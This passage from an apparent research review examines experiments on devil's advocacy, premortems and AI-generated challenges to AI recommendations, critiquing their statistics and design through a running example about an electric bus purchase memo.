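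This would explain why a sincere devil's advocate did no better than an insincere one in Nemeth's second experiment. The group knew what she believed, but she had not chosen to speak up, so it couldn't tell whether she would have thought the matter worth raising. The explanation also suggests that being assigned the role should matter less when people can check the objection, such as a claim that the supplier never tested its buses in July. Nobody can look up the correct payment for pain and suffering, so the speaker's conviction is a large part of the evidence in that case. An experiment could test this by having believers and devil's advocates point out errors that listeners can verify, which neither of Nemeth's tasks allowed.

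People who disagree may also know different things. This probably matters in real meetings, though it can't explain Nemeth's results either, because her script fixed what every dissenter said. The evidence comes from hidden-profile tasks, in which each group member receives some facts that the others lack, and the best choice becomes clear only when the members pool their facts. Klocke reports that in a 2006 experiment by Schulz-Hardt and others, groups whose members initially preferred different options made better decisions, even when nobody favored the right one at the start. This was mainly because they brought up and repeated more information.

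In Klocke's own experiment, however, disagreement led members to argue for their preferences and so share information more one-sidedly, but it also made them less biased in judging the information they heard. Disagreement improved decisions in groups without special training. Decision quality was related to how individual members handled information, not to what happened in the discussion. A dissenter may therefore help by making colleagues evaluate facts more fairly, even if his own presentation is one-sided.

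These explanations rest on a few experiments, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication of Nemeth's two studies or of the 2002 study. More recent work addresses related questions. *Group-level integrative complexity* (2020), for example, examines how groups can better distinguish and combine their members' perspectives. Nemeth's first result came from a single experiment on the thoughts people list after a computer discussion, but it influenced teaching almost at once. She recalls that Dorothy Leonard, a Harvard Business School professor who had recommended devil's advocacy to executives for years, changed her courses after hearing about it at a conference.

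### When nobody disagrees

The practical objection to relying on genuine dissent is that a manager can't order it. If everyone in the transport department likes the bus memo, telling one of them to disagree sincerely makes no sense. Klocke acknowledges that organizations can't always arrange real disagreement and may need a substitute. Kerschreiter and colleagues add that management boards often agree because they select similar people and then socialize them into similar opinions, so the groups that most need a dissenter may be the least likely to have one.

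Sometimes a manager can find a dissenter elsewhere. The Catholic Church established the office of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood, and abolished the traditional position in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. The Church heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant. Nemeth guesses that he improved its scrutiny of the evidence anyway. A city could similarly ask the manager of a bus fleet that went back to diesel to read the memo, provided the department head can tell a relevant grievance from an irrelevant one.

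If no real dissenter is available, the choice is between an assigned challenger and none. Nemeth's second experiment can't show which is better because, as she describes it, every condition had an opponent. Two other findings give some support to assigning a challenger. Frey and Schulz-Hardt found that devil's advocacy reduced one-sided reading, and in Schweiger's experiments judges gave higher ratings to plans from groups with assigned opposition.

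A murder mystery has a correct solution, so an experiment that uses one can provide evidence closer to a detection rate. Roberto (2012) reports such an experiment, conducted with Brian Waddell and Sukki Yoon. In some groups, the researchers told one member to question assumptions, probe lines of thinking and encourage the others to think differently. These groups performed much better than groups given the same mystery without a devil's advocate. However, the groups already had all the clues, and the challenger's job was largely to get people to use them.

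Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) tested an advocacy procedure in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, and Klocke lists their study among those that failed to improve group decisions. Business Standard's *Book Extract* describes the research on devil's advocates in small groups as mixed and does not strongly endorse the practice, although in theory it should help groups whose members hold back what they know. The extract suggests telling the devil's advocate to disclose her own information even when it contradicts the apparent consensus. This task is more specific than opposing the plan, and she can do it sincerely.

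A manager can also change what a group expects to do next. Kerschreiter and colleagues formed like-minded groups of three and offered them ten one-page expert statements, five on each side of a question. Some groups expected to write an essay justifying their decision, and others expected to refute arguments against it in a written debate. The participants were 44 groups of trainee sergeants at a German naval college, who considered whether Germany should have a professional army, and 41 groups of students, who considered whether to shorten their time in college by a year. The table shows the average bias, again measured as supporting minus conflicting items.

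| Groups | Expected to justify their decision | Expected to refute counterarguments |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee sergeants | 1.29 | 1.70 |
| Students | 1.48 | −0.20 |

Expecting a debate removed the students' bias but had no significant effect on the sergeants. Kerschreiter and colleagues suspected that confidence explained the difference, and a further experiment supported this explanation. Moderately confident groups read more opposing material when they expected to face opponents, while highly confident groups preferred supporting material whatever they expected to do.

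The department head could use this by telling the people who favor the bus memo that they will have to answer its critics next week. That would give them a practical reason to open the document about cold climates, without anyone having to pretend to disagree. But the sergeants' results suggest that the people most certain about the memo would read just as selectively as before. The experiment also ended when groups handed in their request forms. Nobody read the articles, so we can't tell how many readers of the right document would have noticed that it undermined their plan.

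## Experiments on premortems

In a premortem, everyone has the same task, so nobody has to play an opponent whose sincerity colleagues may doubt. Klein expected that explaining a failure would help people think of more causes and mention worries they would otherwise keep to themselves. Researchers have tested premortems much less than devil's advocacy, and Collins, in *The premortem*, calls the academic literature on premortems thin.

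### The 30% claim

Klein's 2007 article describing the method cites only one study. He wrote that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found in 1989 that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%." A manager who reads this could reasonably expect a premortem to find 30% more of the real problems in her plan.

According to Collins, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess the quality of those reasons, so Klein had no basis for writing "correctly". Checking whether a reason is correct requires comparing it with the actual cause, as the department head could do by opening the appendix of the bus memo.

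The value of a longer list depends on what people add to it. Suppose each reason that people write about the bus memo has a 3% chance of naming the summer range tests. A list of 10 reasons then has a 26% chance of including the flaw, and a list of 13 has a 33% chance, which would be worth a few minutes' work. But this assumes that the last three reasons are as likely to name the flaw as the first ten. The longer list may add almost nothing if people start with their most serious worries and end with strikes and lawsuits, but it could add a great deal if they leave the impolite reasons until last.

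The claim has changed further as others have repeated it. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 document from a group of US Energy Department contractors, cites Klein's article for an increase of "up to 30%" in the ability to identify risks. SUE Behavioural Design, a training company, promises around a third more reasons than a standard risk review, although the 1989 study compared two ways of imagining an event, not two kinds of meeting.

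The company adds the useful caveat that the extra reasons tend to be concrete and episodic, describing particular events. "A bus stopped outside the hospital in January with an empty battery" gives an approver more to check than "poor planning" does. But "the supplier's factory burned down" is equally concrete, and she would learn nothing about the range from it.

### Certainty and looking back

Unlike an ordinary request for risks, a premortem treats the failure as certain and places it in the past. The table shows how a leader could change either feature without changing the other.

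| | Looking ahead | Looking back |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain failure | "The buses may fail within two years. Why might they?" | "Two years have passed, and the buses may have failed. Why might they have?" |
| Certain failure | "The buses will fail within two years. Why will they?" | "Two years have passed, and the buses have failed. Why did they?" |

An ordinary risk review uses the first question in the top row, and a premortem uses the last question in the bottom row. If people give 30% more reasons in answer to the premortem question, the difference could come from certainty, from looking back, or from both. A researcher can isolate the effect of certainty by comparing two questions in the same column, and the effect of looking back by comparing two in the same row.

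Klein's article credits the gain to imagining that an event has already occurred, but being certain of the outcome probably matters more. According to *The pre-mortem*, a guide to running the exercise with a language model, the 1989 finding was that people gave more reasons, and more specific ones, when the outcome was certain. This may be because someone told that a plan might fail can write down two risks, decide that it probably won't, and stop, while someone told that it did fail has to assume there is a cause to find. A leader who feels silly announcing that two years have passed could perhaps get much of the same effect by saying that the plan will certainly fail.

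Treating failure as certain can also produce false objections, because the leader announces the failure whether or not the plan has a flaw. People can explain why a sound bus purchase failed, and will probably do so easily. To find out how often premortems produce false objections, researchers would have to run them on sound plans too.

### Confidence in a plan

Klein helped run one of the first controlled tests of his own method, reported in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010). According to Collins, 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 influenza (swine flu) epidemic under five conditions, including a premortem, listing pros and cons, and listing only cons.

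Imagining that the plan had failed lowered the students' confidence significantly more than the other methods did, and about twice as much as either kind of list. After the students then thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem condition.

Listing cons also directs people only to what is wrong with a plan, but the premortem had about twice the effect, so attention to weaknesses can't be the whole explanation. Veinott and colleagues credited both the focus on reasons for failure and what they called the certainty frame. But their premortem also placed the failure in the past, so the comparison with the list doesn't separate the effect of certainty from the effect of looking back.

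The recovery matters to anyone who measures success by confidence. In an invented example, a premortem lowers confidence from 80 points out of 100 to 60, and the solutions bring it back to 74. A list of cons lowers it from 80 to 70, and the solutions bring it to 76. Before the solutions, confidence has fallen twice as far in the premortem group, but the two groups finish only 2 points apart. The students are right to feel more confident again if their solutions are good, but the department head is wrong to if her solution to the winter problem is a sentence in the contract about "suitable batteries".

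*Premortem*, by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, describes two small experiments from 2020 that used a much simpler plan. Students imagined that their university had emailed them about a possible security breach and given them five days to change their passwords. They rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that the plan would succeed and how well they understood it, and later rated both again.

In the first experiment, 53 students imagined that the plan had failed completely, imagined that it had succeeded completely, or did an unrelated task. Those who imagined failure lost more confidence than the other two groups (p = 0.024). Ratings of understanding followed a similar pattern, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.077). Imagining success, which the researchers called a "promortem", made no significant difference compared with the unrelated task.

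People who imagine a success also treat an outcome as certain and look back on it, so certainty and hindsight don't seem to lower confidence unless people are explaining a failure. But no group just listed reasons why the plan might fail, so the experiment can't show whether a premortem does more than such a list. Each group also had only about 18 students, and the reported effect of 0.81 standard deviations is large enough to suggest that chance inflated it.

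In the second experiment, 43 students did a premortem either alone or in a group. Keysor and colleagues expected groups to lose more confidence, but found no significant difference. They report an F statistic of 0.85, which doesn't match their p-value of 0.772. An F of 0.085 would match, so the decimal point is probably misplaced, but the result is far from significant with either value. With about 21 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate advantage for groups or for individuals.

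These results do show that a premortem can lower confidence without a meeting. People working alone have nobody to offend, so permission to speak can't be the only reason the exercise works. The department head could therefore run one at her desk, but she would be limited to what she already knew. A depot supervisor who has driven electric buses in the cold can add knowledge that she wouldn't gain just by becoming more skeptical.

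### Longer lists can be reassuring

Sanna and Schwarz (2004) argue that people judge the likelihood of failure partly by how hard it is to think of ways to fail, so thinking of more problems doesn't necessarily make them more worried. Failure seems likely to someone who easily thinks of 3 ways to fail, but someone who struggles to list 12 may conclude that it is unlikely. On this account, thinking of 12 ways to fail has about the same effect as thinking of 3 ways to succeed. Sanna and Schwarz tested this with students who were judging how they would do in a real exam.

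The result of an experiment with audit groups fits this account. Auditing standards require teams to discuss, during planning, how fraud could distort a client's accounts. *Impact of the type of audit team discussions on auditors' generation* (Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa, 2009) compared ordinary group discussions with discussions that followed either premortem instructions or brainstorming guidelines. The premortem and brainstorming groups both did better than the ordinary groups on the quantity and quality of the potential frauds they listed. But across the groups, those that listed more potential frauds judged fraud to be less likely.

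The auditors may have found the last few frauds hard to think of, as Sanna and Schwarz would predict, or they may have felt safer because they had covered everything. Trotman and colleagues did not assign groups to write long or short lists, so something else about the groups could also explain the relationship. An organization can't assume that a team with a long list of risks has become more cautious.

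The risk of false reassurance may depend on how long the exercise lasts. Klein allows a few minutes for writing, whereas the Energy Department contractors allow up to twenty. The longer period gives people more time to remember an obscure problem, but those who can't think of any problems also have longer to decide that the plan must be fairly safe.

### A torpedo with known problems

*How to catch a black swan* (Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, 2016) came closer to measuring whether people find real flaws. It used a scenario based on a historical case in which the planners had missed serious risks. Collins describes the procedure in some detail.

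The researchers randomly assigned 101 experienced program managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either the premortem or brainstorming. Every team received the same plan to add a proximity fuse, which detonates near a target, to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse. The teams had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

A panel of senior faculty then scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. They rated each risk for creativity and plausibility, and each change for creativity and usefulness. A risk or change counted as "quality" only if it scored above 70 on both of its scales. The panel also checked which risks matched the "black swans" of the historical case, the hard-to-predict and potentially catastrophic risks that its planners had missed.

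Premortem teams identified significantly more quality risks, developed more effective changes and were more successful at identifying the black swans. The last result is the closest to a detection rate in the research on premortems, because the panel could check risks against an answer key instead of judging whether they sounded good.

The quality score is less suitable for detecting flaws because it requires creativity. The table applies the same rule to three invented objections to the bus memo.

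| Objection | Creativity | Plausibility | Counts as quality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The range will be too short in January | 55 | 95 | No |
| The supplier will go bankrupt | 30 | 75 | No |
| A new noise rule will require louder buses | 85 | 75 | Yes |

The first objection is about the real flaw but fails because anyone who has owned an electric car might think of it. Rewarding creativity is reasonable when the aim is to find surprises, but the flaw in an AI draft may be quite ordinary.

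Matching risks to history gives a team no credit for predicting a different disaster that was equally likely but didn't happen. The panel also had to decide whether vague items, such as "the fuse goes off at the wrong time", were matches. Because the panel didn't know which technique each team had used, generous matching wouldn't by itself favor the premortem, but it would favor long lists. None of these scores penalized a team for adding worthless risks.

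The experiment also had only 17 to 25 teams, since each had four to six people. That is around ten teams for each technique, so the researchers may well have overestimated the premortem's advantage. Gallop's (2018) dissertation on the comparison, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, found the premortem superior in three of the hypothesis tests, but evidently not in all of them.

Gallop and colleagues thought that premortems helped teams overcome "deliberate ignorance" and hear different points of view. They observed how often members offered new risks, built on one another's ideas, gave a different perspective or criticized an idea. Someone working alone gets none of this interaction, so the gains in this experiment, unlike the drop in confidence, may depend on having a team.

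### Plans that people carry out

In a test of performance, 52 army cadets worked in teams to complete six field exercises under time pressure. They used a premortem in half of the exercises and a standard military method of evaluating plans in the other half. With the premortem, the teams committed fewer fouls and were less likely to stay stuck on one approach. They took no longer to plan and carry out the exercises. *Premortem light*, which describes what appears to be the same test, adds that the teams' plans were better with the premortem.

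Comparing each team with itself removes differences in ability, which helps greatly when there are few teams. The cadets' usual method was also harder to beat than no review, since they presumably knew it well. A researcher using this design still has to balance the order of the methods, because teams will improve over six exercises and that will favor the method they use later.

The fouls are better evidence than a fall in confidence because they happened while the cadets were carrying out their plans. But the cadets who imagined the failure could avoid it themselves a few minutes later, whereas the person in the transport department who writes "ran flat in the cold" may have no say in which buses the city buys.

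Other experiments compared the premortem with a worst-case exercise, in which people consider the worst outcome a plan could have. In one, 72 people from university organizations used one of the two methods on their own group's plan for an engineering task, and the numbers of reasons and solutions they produced did not differ significantly between methods. But when 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, those who used a premortem produced more reasons. In that experiment, groups produced more solutions than individuals.

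One explanation is that people need less help with a plan they know. They may already know its weaknesses and list them whichever question they are asked. If so, a premortem would help an approver more with an AI draft than with a plan of her own. But the two experiments also differed in other ways, and the first may have missed a modest effect.

In both experiments, the two methods led people to different kinds of reasons, and in the engineering task, to different kinds of solutions as well. An organization that uses only one method could therefore miss a whole category of problems, even if its list is long. Spending ten minutes on the second method might add more than spending ten more minutes on the first.

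### Blaming the weather

The largest set of experiments found an unwelcome side effect. *Problems with Premortems*, by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, describes three preregistered studies and a pilot, with a total of 2,345 participants. Participants predicted basketball playoffs (937) or fantasy football results (708), set themselves a health goal (615), or tried to solve anagrams (85).

Participants first made their prediction or set their goal. Those in the premortem condition then imagined a bad outcome and gave at least two reasons for it. Others explained a good outcome, which the researchers called a "preparade". In the other two conditions, participants either explained an outcome without being steered toward a good or bad one, or did nothing. Each study used three of the four conditions. Participants could then try to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing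 their prediction, and they reported their confidence.

The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with the preparade. Sanna and Schwarz would expect thoughts of failure to be discouraging when they come to mind easily, as two reasons do. But people who imagined failure blamed it more on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and less on their own skill or effort, which Gandhi and colleagues call a self-serving attribution bias. They found no differences in whether people took action to improve their results.

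The bus memo shows why the choice of cause matters. Explaining the stranded buses by "an unusually cold winter" raises the right subject but treats the failure as bad luck, whereas "we never checked when the supplier tested the range" describes the same January failure as a mistake the department can still avoid. Each would count as one reason, and either might lower confidence, but the department head can learn what to do only from the second.

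Blaming outside causes is sometimes reasonable rather than biased. Someone who predicts a basketball series has no control over the players, so an injury is a sensible explanation for a wrong prediction. The researchers can show that people explain imagined failures and successes differently, but it is harder to tell which explanations are more accurate. The health goals are closer to a manager's situation because people have considerable influence over whether they meet them.

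The lack of additional action is more worrying for anyone who hopes that doubt will lead to checking. The basketball study had three conditions of about 310 people each, which should have given it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.22 standard deviations in a continuous measure of action, so it was unlikely to miss a large effect. Klein could fairly reply that predicting basketball games online is different from working in a project team, and that in his procedure the manager's explicit task is to use the list to strengthen the plan.

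The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was more optimistic. Quoted in Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017), he guessed that a premortem would rarely cause anyone to abandon a plan but would probably lead to beneficial adjustments. The torpedo teams did recommend better changes, which partly supports him, but they were told to recommend changes, while Gandhi's participants were free to do nothing.

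Gandhi and colleagues' work later appeared as *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) in the *Academy of Management Proceedings*. They do not seem to have followed it with a full journal article.

### Premortems at nuclear sites

Energy Department contractors have used premortems on real projects for years. They tried one at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility, soon after Klein's article appeared, and listed 46 risks in about two hours. The Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG) later examined 39 premortems from the site, which had identified 1,232 risks in total, with between 11 and 60 in each.

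Their version is more elaborate than Klein's. The facilitator describes a failure so bad that former team members avoid eye contact in the street. The team may include "wild cards", experienced people from outside the project who are likely to challenge the usual view. The briefing also covers the first period of operation, so that people don't think only about construction. This rule would suit the bus memo, because a team that imagines only the purchase going wrong may never consider what could happen in January.

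After a premortem, the projects looked for further risks by reviewing their work element by element, using guide lists and other aids. Of the 425 risks that eventually reached the project registers, the official lists of risks to manage, 313 (74%) had come from premortems. EFCOG concludes that the method identifies the vast majority of risks.

This percentage leaves out the risks that both methods missed, so it isn't a detection rate. The premortem also came first, so it got credit for any risk that the later review would have found too. If the projects had run the review first, it might have supplied most of the register.

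Two independent searches would give a better estimate. If the first finds n₁ risks, the second finds n₂ and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂/m

If a premortem finds 30 risks, a separate team finds 20, and 15 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 (30 × 20 ÷ 15), so the premortem found 75% of them. If only 5 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 120 and the premortem found 25%. The formula assumes that the searches are independent and that every risk is equally easy to find. Obvious risks tend to appear on both lists, which makes the estimated total too low and overstates the share the premortem found. EFCOG's figures don't allow this rough calculation because the second review recorded only additional risks.

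EFCOG also concluded that both methods found similar proportions of major, moderate and low risks. The document gives exactly the same percentages for both: 6% force majeure (events beyond anyone's control), 13% high, 41% moderate and 40% low. It seems more likely that somebody pasted the same chart twice than that the results matched by chance. The comparison needs checking against the original records.

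The claim that premortems are far more efficient than other techniques is also hard to assess. EFCOG measured their success by the number of risks documented and the time taken, and calculated a rate of one risk every 3.5 minutes. It did not assign similar projects to another method or report how many of the risks later caused trouble. The records do show that technical teams can complete the exercise in half a day and that many of the results are carried into formal planning. EFCOG recommends never using a premortem as a project's only risk assessment.

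Klein's anecdotes, unlike the contractors' totals, describe what people did about a particular risk. When the quiet team member warned that an algorithm would run too slowly on field laptops, the developers revealed a powerful shortcut that they had been reluctant to mention. The team adopted it, and the project succeeded. In another organization, an executive blamed the imagined failure on a lack of time to prepare for a corporate review, which nobody had mentioned in a 90-minute kickoff meeting. The manager changed the schedule. However, Klein invented the method and chose these examples himself, and he doesn't say how many premortems led to no changes.

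Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used premortems in government, warn that the results may leak to the press or Congress and weaken support for a strategy. They have therefore held theirs quietly, in a trusted group, without a written record. This may make people more candid, but nobody can check later whether the group found the flaw.

### When confidence should fall

Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. Confidence in a plan should match how often such plans succeed, because this minimizes the average squared error. Suppose a premortem lowers a manager's confidence from 90% to 70%. Her forecast improves if 60% of such plans succeed, but gets worse if 85% do. The change helps whenever the true rate is below 80%, halfway between her old and new confidence.

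The epidemic plan and the password email were scenarios with no known success rate, so nobody could calculate how accurate the students' confidence was. The experiments therefore show that premortems reduce confidence, but not that they make it more accurate. Sports predictions are more promising for testing accuracy because a researcher can compare confidence with the eventual results.

Confidence that is accurate on average may not help an approver choose between drafts. Suppose 20 in 100 AI drafts are flawed and she is 90% confident in each. If a premortem lowers her confidence to 80% in every draft, her confidence matches the overall success rate, but she still can't tell which 20 to reject. If it instead lowers her confidence to 50% in the flawed drafts and 87.5% in the sound ones, the average is again 80%, but the average squared error falls from 0.16 to about 0.06, and she knows which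 drafts to examine more closely.

*Known Unknowns* (2015) reviews research in which people become overconfident because they see their evidence as especially predictive. The 300-kilometer figure in the bus memo is evidence of this kind, since it is accurate for July but much less informative about January. A premortem would help more if it led the department head to question that figure than if it left her vaguely pessimistic about the whole memo, including the parts that are right.

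Pessimism can also lead people to choose a worse plan. Miller and Rosenblum warn that participants may weaken or delay a strategy in a futile attempt to remove all risk, and that a plan with very little risk may offer very little benefit. For example, the transport department could avoid every problem with electric buses by keeping its old diesels for another ten years, but it would also go without the benefits of switching.

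Sometimes people need a wider range of expectations rather than a gloomier forecast. *Managing Overconfidence* (Russo and Paul Schoemaker, MIT Sloan Management Review) describes a manufacturer whose staff predicted sales of 23 to 35 units a day. The company designed a highly automated factory for that narrow range. A recession then pushed sales well below 23, and the factory lost an enormous amount of money. In a premortem, someone might have blamed "a recession". Although a recession wouldn't have been the planners' fault, the answer would have been useful if it had led the company to ask what the factory would cost to run at 15 units a day.

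## Experiments in which people receive challenges to an AI recommendation

Most participants in the premortem experiments examined plans that people had written. When an AI system writes the recommendation, any trust or distrust people already have in such systems also affects how they respond to a challenge. Researchers who study this usually choose questions with known answers so they can count both over-reliance (following wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice).

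### Counting both errors

An experiment without a challenger shows how to count the results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI system that was right in 75% of trials. They overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and the advice was correct in most of those. The table shows the results per 100 trials.

| | AI is right (75 trials) | AI is wrong (25 trials) |
|---|---|---|
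| Participants follow the advice | 54.2 | 15.3 |
| Participants override it | 20.8 | 9.7 |

Participants followed wrong advice in 15.3 of 25 trials (61% over-reliance) and rejected right advice in 20.8 of 75 (28% under-reliance). They responded appropriately in about 64 trials, fewer than the 75 they would have got right by following every recommendation. They rejected a larger share of the wrong advice than of the right advice, so they weren't overriding at random, but there was three times as much right advice to reject.

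If rejecting correct advice is as bad as accepting wrong advice, a challenger that makes people reject more advice helps only when more than half of the additional rejections are of wrong advice. In this experiment, about a third of all rejections were of wrong advice.

The researchers also gave some participants a separate recommendation for each type of data, an explanation, or both. Appropriate responses rose from 61.8% with plain advice to 66.9% with both additions. The score rose because participants followed the AI more often, and the AI was right three times in four, not because they became better at telling right advice from wrong. If an AI is usually wrong, a challenger could similarly raise the score by making people reject more of its advice, whether right or wrong, so accuracy alone is not enough to judge a challenger.

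### A language model joins the discussion

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of an AI challenger. Groups of three strangers predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each participant read eight facts about the defendant, such as age, race and criminal record, and made a prediction. The group then saw a prediction from an AI model called RiskComp and discussed the case by text chat. Members could change their minds, and the majority decided. In all, 350 people in 120 groups completed eight cases.

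The challenger was GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. It argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the group's initial majority view. In some groups it posted three objections of under 20 words each at the start, and in others it replied throughout the discussion. The table lists the number of groups for each version. Another 24 groups had no challenger.

| Target | Objects once | Replies throughout |
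|---|---|---|
| The AI's prediction | 28 | 28 |
| The group's majority | 23 | 17 |

The interactive version first classified each message as an analysis of the case, a question or neither. If the message was an analysis, the system checked whether the writer agreed with the position under attack before writing a sentence or two of criticism.

Different groups judged different defendants, some of them harder to predict than others. To make the groups comparable, Chiang and colleagues standardized each result with the formula

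z = (M − μ)/σ

where M is 1 if the group decided correctly and 0 if it didn't, μ is the average result of all groups that judged the same defendant, and σ is the standard deviation of those results. If 60% of groups judge a defendant correctly, σ is about 0.49, so a correct group scores 0.82 and an incorrect one −1.22. A correct answer earns more on a harder case. A group's standardized accuracy is its average score over the eight cases. The researchers used the same method to measure how often groups followed RiskComp when it was right and when it was wrong.

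Groups with the interactive critic of the AI scored 0.135 standard deviations higher on accuracy than groups with no challenger (p = 0.047). The standard deviation of a result that can only be 0 or 1 is at most 0.5, so the estimated gain is at most about 7 percentage points, or roughly half a case out of eight. The true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to about one case in eight (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269 standard deviations).

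No version of the challenger significantly reduced groups' reliance on wrong predictions, although that is the main reason to challenge an AI recommendation. The interactive critic did not significantly increase reliance on right predictions either, so its gain in accuracy probably came from groups following slightly more right predictions and slightly fewer wrong ones.

The critic that challenged the AI only once may have had the opposite of its intended effect. Groups that read its three objections followed RiskComp's correct predictions slightly more often than groups with no challenger (0.200, p = 0.062). The difference may be due to chance, but if it is real, the weak objections may have reassured people that nobody could find a serious flaw in the prediction.

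### Defendants unlike those in the training data

Chiang and colleagues had built a flaw into RiskComp. They removed from its training data all Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult offenses, so the model had little basis for predicting what such people would do. Its accuracy was 66% on a general test but 48% on this group.

Participants had no warning of this from their preparation. They practiced alone on eight defendants and learned the true outcomes, and RiskComp was right about six of them. None of the practice cases involved a Black defendant with few earlier offenses. In the group task, RiskComp's accuracy was 37.5% for such defendants and 62.5% for the kinds participants had seen in practice. A critic that always opposed RiskComp would have been right in five out of eight cases of the unfamiliar kind.

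Even with these odds, the challengers did not reliably help. The interactive critic's gain in accuracy came mostly from the familiar cases (0.122, p = 0.069). On the unfamiliar cases, the interactive challengers seemed to reduce over-reliance, but the differences were not significant.

The experiment was poorly suited to detecting such an effect, because each group judged only two unfamiliar defendants. The largest estimate for these cases was an increase of 0.619 in following correct predictions among groups with the one-off critic of the AI (p = 0.081). But RiskComp was right about only three of the eight unfamiliar defendants in the pool, so a group that drew two at random would get fewer than one correct prediction on average, and more than a third of groups would get none.

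The challenger also lacked the information it needed. In one group, it asked whether RiskComp was biased against Black defendants. This was close to the real flaw, but the challenger had received only the defendant's profile and the prediction, so it gave the group nothing specific to check. A precise objection would have been that the training data contained no Black defendants with few earlier offenses. Chiang and colleagues suggest giving the challenger a description of the training data. The challenger of the bus memo would likewise need the appendix with the test dates.

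### One significant result among many tests

The gain of 0.135 has a p-value just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and it was one of many comparisons. Chiang and colleagues compared each of four challengers with no challenger on three outcomes, which makes 12 tests. They repeated these tests separately for familiar and unfamiliar defendants, bringing the total to 36.

If no challenger had any effect and the first 12 tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be

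1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

The tests are not really independent, since they share a comparison group and their outcomes overlap, but the calculation gives an idea of the risk. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0042 for 12 tests. The reported p-value of 0.047 is about eleven times as large.

Critics of the AI did somewhat better overall than critics of the majority (p = 0.064), which favors the result because the interactive critic of the AI is one of the two in the better pair. But this comparison uses some of the same groups, so it is not independent support. The accuracy gain is a reasonable hypothesis to test in a larger experiment, but an organization shouldn't count on it yet.

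The evidence that the challenger increased discussion is much stronger. Groups with the interactive critic of the AI wrote about 198 more words than groups with no challenger (p < 0.001), a difference that would remain significant after the correction. The challenger may also have slightly improved the groups' decisions.

### Better decisions, lower ratings

Members of groups with an interactive critic of the AI were the most accurate but rated their own performance lowest, at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 4.42 in groups with a one-off critic. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful than people with no critic did (3.82 compared with 4.41).

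Chiang and colleagues think the constant argument caused discomfort even though it may have helped. It could also have given people a more realistic view of a hard task. RiskComp was right in only about 4.5 of a group's eight cases on average, so even a rating of 4.11 may have been too high. Either way, a department that chose among challengers by asking its staff how well they had done could easily drop the one that worked best.

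Some of the annoyance came from flaws in the challenger. Its replies repeated arguments, included questions about facts missing from the profiles, and sometimes arrived after the conversation had moved on. One participant suggested ignoring it: "Let the devil dance by its own". In response to the challenger's point that a defendant's current charge was a misdemeanor, another participant saw no need to look beyond the defendant's 19 earlier crimes. A newer model would probably repeat itself less and reply faster, but it might still annoy people who have already made up their minds.

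### Recommender, analyzer and devil's advocate

Chiang's challengers spoke after participants had seen the AI's prediction. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, tried replacing the recommendation altogether. They had 140 people sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. Participants chose a category, received help from an AI system and then gave a final answer. The help came in one of three forms:

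- A recommender named the category that the AI considered most likely and highlighted words for and against it.
- An analyzer highlighted words for and against every category and marked two as plausible, without recommending one.
- A devil's advocate highlighted only words that counted against the participant's own choice and marked another category to consider. It did this even when the AI agreed with the participant.

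People working without help got about 80% of the items right. Ma and colleagues used a model with 90% accuracy in half of the experiment and one with 65% accuracy in the other half, and they told participants which accuracy to expect.

With the better model, people who used the recommender were more accurate than those who used the analyzer or the devil's advocate. With the weaker model, those who used the analyzer were the most accurate, but the difference was significant only in comparison with the devil's advocate.

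Ma and colleagues conclude that the devil's advocate consistently reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. The claim about over-reliance is slightly too strong. With the weaker model, over-reliance was significantly lower with the devil's advocate than with the recommender, but with the better model, the significant difference they report is between the devil's advocate and the analyzer. The better model was also wrong about only two of the 20 items, so the over-reliance scores for that model depend on how people handled those two.

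The measure itself is rather loose. It is

over-reliance = wrong final answers when the AI is wrong / all cases in which the AI is wrong

and under-reliance is the same fraction for cases in which the AI is right. Suppose an item is about business, the AI classifies it as politics and a participant chooses entertainment. The participant has not followed the AI at all but still counts as over-relying on it. People who worked with the devil's advocate never even saw the AI's recommendation, so "over-reliance" in their case means that they went wrong on the same items as the AI.

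The increase in under-reliance is easier to explain. If participants' first answers were right about 80% of the time, the devil's advocate challenged four right answers for every wrong one. It would have needed to be much more persuasive against the wrong answers to do as much good as harm. Participants were also reluctant to keep using it, whichever model they had.

In this design, the challenge targeted the person's own first answer rather than an AI draft. Someone who has just called an item "politics" may defend that choice out of pride, whereas the department head has no such attachment to a memo she didn't write. But she also has no first answer of her own to fall back on if she comes to doubt the memo.

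### Junior members of a group

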